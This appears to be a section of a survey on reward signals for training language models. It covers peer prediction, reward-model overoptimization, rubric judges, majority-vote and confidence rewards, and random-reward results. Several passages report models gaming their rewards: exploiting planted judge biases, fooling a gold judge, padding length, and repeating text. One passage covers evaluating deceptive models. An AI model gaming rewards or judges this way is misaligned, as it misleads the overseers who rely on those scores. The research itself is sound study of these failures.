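Paying people to agree with one another doesn't work. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of joke, one that offends 40% of people and one that offends 10%. Raters know this, but their own reaction is their only clue to which kind they are reading. An offended rater concludes there is an 80% chance that the joke is the more offensive kind, and so expects 34% of other people to be offended. A rater who isn't offended expects 22%. Both are more likely to match another rater by saying "not offensive", so the offended rater has a reason to lie.

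In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a form of peer prediction that turns each rater's answer into a forecast of another rater's answer. If a rater says "offensive", the organiser enters a 34% chance that another rater, chosen at random, will say the same. If the rater says "not offensive", the organiser enters 22%. The organiser then scores the forecast with a strictly proper rule. When the others are honest, an offended rater has an expected Brier score of 0.224 for telling the truth and 0.239 for lying, where lower is better. Raters who are not offended also get a better expected score by telling the truth.

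#### The Bayesian truth serum

Miller and colleagues' method requires the organiser to know the figures of 34% and 22%. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, gets the same information from the raters. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The rater then earns

ln(actual share of the chosen answer / average predicted share of it),

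where the average is a geometric mean. A second payment rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The first payment favours answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The table gives it for the two kinds of joke when everyone is honest.

| Kind of joke | Share saying "offensive" | Average prediction | Payment for "offensive" | Payment for "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
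| More offensive | 40% | 26% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| Milder | 10% | 23% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

An offended rater thinks there is an 80% chance of being in the first row, so their expected score is 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83, or +0.17, for saying "offensive" and −0.12 for saying "not offensive". A rater who isn't offended expects +0.02 for answering honestly and −0.33 for lying. Honest answers have the higher expected score because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so they expect their own answer to be surprisingly common.

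Prelec's proof assumes a very large group of raters who would all draw the same conclusions from the same reaction. It shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning it is a rater's best choice if everyone else is honest.

#### Agreeing to say nothing

The peer prediction scheme above has other equilibria. Suppose all the raters say "not offensive" whatever they think. Each rater's forecast of 22% is then scored against a peer who never says "offensive", which gives a Brier score of 0.048. The average is 0.185 if everybody is honest, so the raters score much better (lower) when their answers contain no information.

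In 2014 Alice Gao and colleagues had online workers play a repeated game with peer prediction payments. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Without such payments, most players told the truth.

The truth serum resists this failure. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone else will too, each person scores ln(1/1), or zero, compared with an average of +0.06 for honesty. Another remedy, proposed by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, rewards two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts how often their answers match on different items. In the example, honest raters agree on 67% of jokes and would match on 62.5% of unrelated pairs, so they score 0.045. Raters who always say "not offensive" match every time in both cases, so they score zero.

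But raters can still coordinate by all answering an easier question. If half the jokes contain a swear word and everyone calls only those jokes offensive, they agree on every joke and on half the unrelated pairs. They earn 0.5, eleven times what they would earn for honesty. Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown later showed that this problem is unavoidable when raters can see such easy clues. They also found that if a trusted person can check a few items, rewarding only agreement with those checks is better than adding the checks to a peer prediction scheme.

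Tests on language models have been more encouraging. In 2026 Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen used peer prediction, which rewards a model's answer according to how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answers. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made less truthful. Training on this reward restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction also remained useful for evaluating deceptive models more than 100 times the predicting model's size, while ordinary language-model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

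This may work partly because independently invented answers rarely resemble each other, so one doesn't help predict the next model's answer. Misconceptions that many models learned from the same training data are a harder case, because repeating one does help predict the other models' answers.

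## Learned and self-generated rewards compared with outside truth

Peer prediction can reward answers without an answer key, but most developers who lack a key use a simpler reward, either a learned one from a model of human judgement or a self-generated one from the agent's own outputs.

Learned rewards can be used for tasks that no program can check, such as writing a clear summary or a tactful reply, because people can usually tell which of two outputs they prefer. Self-generated rewards need no labels, so a model can train on any question somebody can write down. Both kinds of reward often improve a model at first but can make it worse if training continues long enough.

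### How a reward model learns from comparisons

To build a learned reward, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks people which answer in each pair is better. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number r. The usual formula, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, turns two of these numbers into a forecast of a person's choice:

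P(person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, it forecasts a 73% chance that the person chose A. Training improves the logarithmic score of such forecasts, so the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The reward model is therefore itself a forecaster, trained under a strictly proper rule on an outside truth, which is what people chose. Adding 100 to every score would leave the forecasts unchanged because they depend only on differences between scores, so a single score doesn't show whether an answer is good.

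The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the agent on its scores. From then on, nobody compares the reward model's predictions with people's choices, even though the agent starts to write answers unlike those in the original pairs.

### Why true quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of an agent's answers changes as the agent is optimized against a learned reward model. Tracking quality with human labels would have been expensive, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized an agent's answers against a small model, and tracked how the gold model scored them.

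They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which takes n answers from the agent and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With both methods, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this decline overoptimization.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized agent and the original, which measures how far the agent has moved. Gao and colleagues found that the change in the gold score closely followed

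- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets the later losses. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

For best-of-n sampling, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.83, the best of 150 raises it by 1.00, and the best of 10,000 raises it by only 0.81, slightly less than the best of 10. The real curve was regular enough that a formula fitted to values of n up to 1,000 predicted the results up to 60,000.

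Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Picking high scores then selects partly for luck, so true quality rises only half as much as the score, but it still rises. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better in the original comparisons, the reward model may always score longer answers higher, and the agent will keep adding text long after it stops helping.

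Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward model was hardly better than chance. A KL penalty helped no more than stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculate that collecting fresh comparisons during training should help. If the developer covers the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by βd ln k. Gao and colleagues didn't test the calculation's assumption that α and β stay the same in every round.

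The main weakness of the experiment is that its gold standard was itself a reward model. The results show what an agent loses when a small model imitates the gold model imperfectly, but not what more it loses when the gold model differs from what people want. The small models may also share some of the gold model's mistakes, which the gold score can't reveal.

Later work has the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train an agent directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it used GPT-4 to judge the answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no clear law for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. A developer would want such a law when deciding how many comparisons to buy.

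### Rubrics and judges

A rubric replaces the single preference with a list of criteria, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. For a question about a child's fever, one criterion might be that the answer explains when to see a doctor. People can read and correct the list, which is harder to do with a reward model's parameters.

Gupta and Joshi describe some evidence for this approach in their survey of verifier errors. A judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard set of preferences, but training on its scores produced better agents.

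A rubric can fail because the judge applies it wrongly or because the criteria leave out something important. Work by Mahmoud and colleagues, also in the survey, separates these two failures. When they trained a model with a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But when other judges compared that model's answers with the original model's without a rubric, they preferred the original's on 78.4% of prompts, so the stronger judge had not fixed the gaps in the criteria.

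Agents don't find every weakness in a judge. In another experiment in the survey, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two. An auditing agent that didn't see the judge flagged all six affected runs.

A stronger judge can also make the problem harder to see. According to Gupta and Joshi, Liu and colleagues found that models learned to exploit judges that didn't reason before answering, whatever the judges' size. Models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the "gold" judge used to evaluate them. These models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test, and nobody could tell from that score alone whether they had fooled the judge or produced excellent writing.

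### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority-vote rewards suit questions with a short final answer that nobody has looked up. The best-known version, from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and uses the most common one as the label.
3. An attempt earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
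4. GRPO trains the model on 32 of the attempts.

Zuo and colleagues applied this to the questions from several tests, without using the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On MATH-500, the method did nearly as well as training on the test's true answers. A single attempt by the trained model was also, on average, more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the model had learned more than to repeat its old majority answers.

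At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, suppose the right answer is 12. Of ten attempts, two answer 7, one answers 12, and the rest give seven different wrong answers. The label is 7, so the two attempts that answer 7 are wrongly rewarded, and the one that answers 12 wrongly gets nothing. The other seven correctly get nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right. In the real run, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the attempts, so most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong label.

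High reward accuracy can't by itself explain why the method works, although Zuo and colleagues offer the 92% as a reason. If a model is right 13% of the time, a checker that rejects everything gives the right reward 87% of the time and teaches the model nothing. In the example, the two attempts that answered 7 get an advantage of +0.8 and all the others get −0.2, including the right one. J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is −0.22. It is negative whenever the most common answer is wrong and at least one attempt is right.

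Taking more votes doesn't always help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a model whose most common answer is wrong from a sample in which the model's most common answer happens to lose the vote. More attempts fix only the second problem. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time, the right answer wins a vote among five attempts about 41% of the time, but a vote among 101 attempts only about 16% of the time.

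### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang gave a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026). Each training update combines hundreds of questions and changes parameters that all of them share. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless the errors on many questions push the parameters in the same direction.

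Suppose 64 questions in a batch have wrong labels, and each error pushes the parameters by one unit. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel and add up to about √64, or 8 units, but if they all point the same way, they add up to 64. Pushes from correct labels share a direction, because good reasoning on one problem resembles good reasoning on another, so they add up much faster than unrelated errors do.

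Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the average update under each reward with the update under the true answers. They used the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The table gives their estimates for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

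| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, with about 20% of rewards reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, with the same share reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |
| The model's own confidence | Not applicable | 0.90 |
| Length of the answer | Not applicable | −0.42 |

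The first two rows have the same error rate but very different effects. Majority-vote errors behaved like random ones, and the cosine was close to 1 on all five models tested, including two Llama models. On one batch, the majority-vote update was expected to improve performance on 82% of the questions whose own label was wrong. The reward model's cosine was also high, at 0.98, but its errors favour certain kinds of answer on every question, so a larger batch doesn't remove them.

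Training on majority votes and on true answers both raised accuracy, but true answers raised it more. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer from 64 attempts had risen by 2.6 and 9.9 points, respectively. Majority votes therefore produced about nine tenths of the first gain but only about a quarter of the second. True answers helped most on problems where the model's usual answer was wrong.

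Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for a short time. Even over nine steps, the errors had begun to accumulate slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

### When majority-vote training collapses

Majority-vote rewards look much worse in longer runs. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. In one such run, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 steps. Even with carefully tuned settings, the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

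In their theory, with a KL penalty of strength c, the best response to a fixed majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/c). If c is 1, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three successive updates. A real update moves only part of the way, but it still favors the majority answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

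In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse when training on 32 or 128 problems, but every run with 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems improved the model's scores on other tests even when the problems were chosen because nearly all their majority answers were wrong. These results make the improvement on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, easier to reconcile with the collapses.

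He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model less. A simpler reason may also be that training on a few problems soon stops by itself, because once all attempts at a problem agree, they get equal rewards and GRPO learns nothing more from it. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, recommend fresh and varied problems, because errors could build up when a model keeps returning to the same ones. The experiments with 32 problems are evidence against that advice, at least for sets that small.

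#### Which models benefit

The choice of model matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used majority votes as rewards on 1,024 problems and found lasting gains only in Qwen models specialized in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

The models that failed often reached right answers through steps that didn't support them, according to a language-model judge. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained a Llama model on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems before the reinforcement learning began. Majority-vote rewards then improved the model, and the gain was larger if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't have this effect. The earlier failure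 was therefore not a fixed property of Llama models, although the experiment doesn't prove that better-supported reasoning caused the improvement.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, had more success with an instruction-tuned Llama model. The model wrote its own practice questions and trained on its majority answers, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 47.6 to 52.6 after three rounds. Training on true answers raised the score to 49.7, but for only one round. After one round of self-training, the score was 48.6. Throughout training, Fang and colleagues also removed questions on which the model's attempts agreed too much or too little. Without this filter, the model learned to exploit the reward, so the filter may explain why they succeeded with a Llama model and Rahman and colleagues did not.

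### Rewarding confidence

A model's confidence can be a good guide when choosing among finished answers. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each solution by the average probability that a model gives to the tokens of the final answer. On RewardMATH, where a scorer has to pick the one right solution out of ten, this method was correct 40.2% of the time with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 37.3% for the best trained reward model tested. With a smaller Qwen model, it was correct 27.1% of the time, about twice as often as when the same model graded each solution.

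Du and colleagues were selecting among answers, and their training method also uses the true answers. Training on confidence alone removes the protection of a proper scoring rule, because the reward doesn't depend on the outcome and is always highest when the model is certain.

The reward formula determines how the model goes wrong. One version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003, so the model that He and colleagues trained this way learned to write very short answers. Two versions that average over the tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from being equal, failed more gradually, but it collapsed in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried.

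Freezing the scorer doesn't prevent a model from exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a model began to exploit a self-certainty reward from a frozen copy of itself near step 100, while a reward from the current model kept working for 150 steps. Longer runs that used the current model's reward collapsed elsewhere.

Asking a model to check its own answers works better when checking is much easier than answering. He et al. tried this on puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Calculating the result of a proposed solution is simple, and accuracy kept improving during training. They classify this as an external reward, although the model still does the checking, so the reward's reliability depends on the model's arithmetic.

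#### What the training record shows

Agreement and confidence rise in both good and bad runs, so a developer cannot tell from either that answers are getting worse. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' theorem about training logs.

He and colleagues propose using the moment of collapse as a test of how much a model would gain from training on true answers. Models that collapsed later gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and they measure that accuracy against the true answers, although they describe the test as needing no true answers.

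Even a test score can fail to show that a model has lost abilities. In one study of majority-vote training that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed level or rose. Accuracy can rise despite these losses if a model becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve.

### Rewards assigned at random

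According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points in 2025 using random rewards. Rewards based on true answers raised it by 29.1 points. A random reward has a J of zero, so it shouldn't have taught the model anything. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

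Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the limit GRPO places on how far an update can move a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 would reach 1 before it reached the limit. Random updates then tend to strengthen what the model already does often. For this Qwen model, that included code-style reasoning, which seems to suit such problems.

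*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that the model had already seen the test problems (see the section on verifiers). On a new benchmark of problems the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal. They also found that models outside the Qwen family improved, and they attribute this to the strength of the model.

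Memorization best explains why the gain faded on newer problems, since a better style of reasoning should have helped there too. It explains the results for the other model families less well, unless their training data also included the tests. The explanations can all be partly true, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

The dispute matters for every comparison between reward sources. In the Qwen experiment, random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from true answers, so the remaining 7.7 points depended on the rewards being right. A new reward that carries no information could therefore look nearly as good as the truth on this model and test. Zuo and colleagues' headline result uses the same model, whose training data may also include AIME 2024. Their gain for Llama-3.1-8B, from 48.6 to 63.7 on MATH-500, is smaller but more persuasive, because random rewards did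 little for Llama models.

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. A fair comparison of reward sources would include a run with random rewards, more than one model family, and test problems written after the models' training cutoff.

### Comparing the sources of reward

The table compares the usual case for each source. The first column, outside truth, covers a wide range of costs and delays because it includes both verifiers and real-world events.

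| | Outside truth | Learned reward | Self-generated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Events, measurements, proof checkers and tests | Earlier human judgements, or a language model's imitation of them | The model's own attempts and probabilities |
| Cost | Almost nothing for checking a sum, very high for a clinical trial | Thousands of human comparisons or a written rubric, plus running the scorer | Extra computing only |
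| Speed | Seconds to years | Seconds, once the reward model or rubric exists | Seconds |
| Typical error | A faulty record, a right answer rejected or a wrong one accepted | High scores for features that people usually like, such as length, even where they no longer help | High scores for popular or confident mistakes |
| Can the developer notice the error from inside? | Not from the verdicts alone; an independent check of some answers can reveal it | Not from the score, which can rise as quality falls; new human judgements can reveal it | Not from agreement or confidence, which rise either way; some true answers can reveal it |
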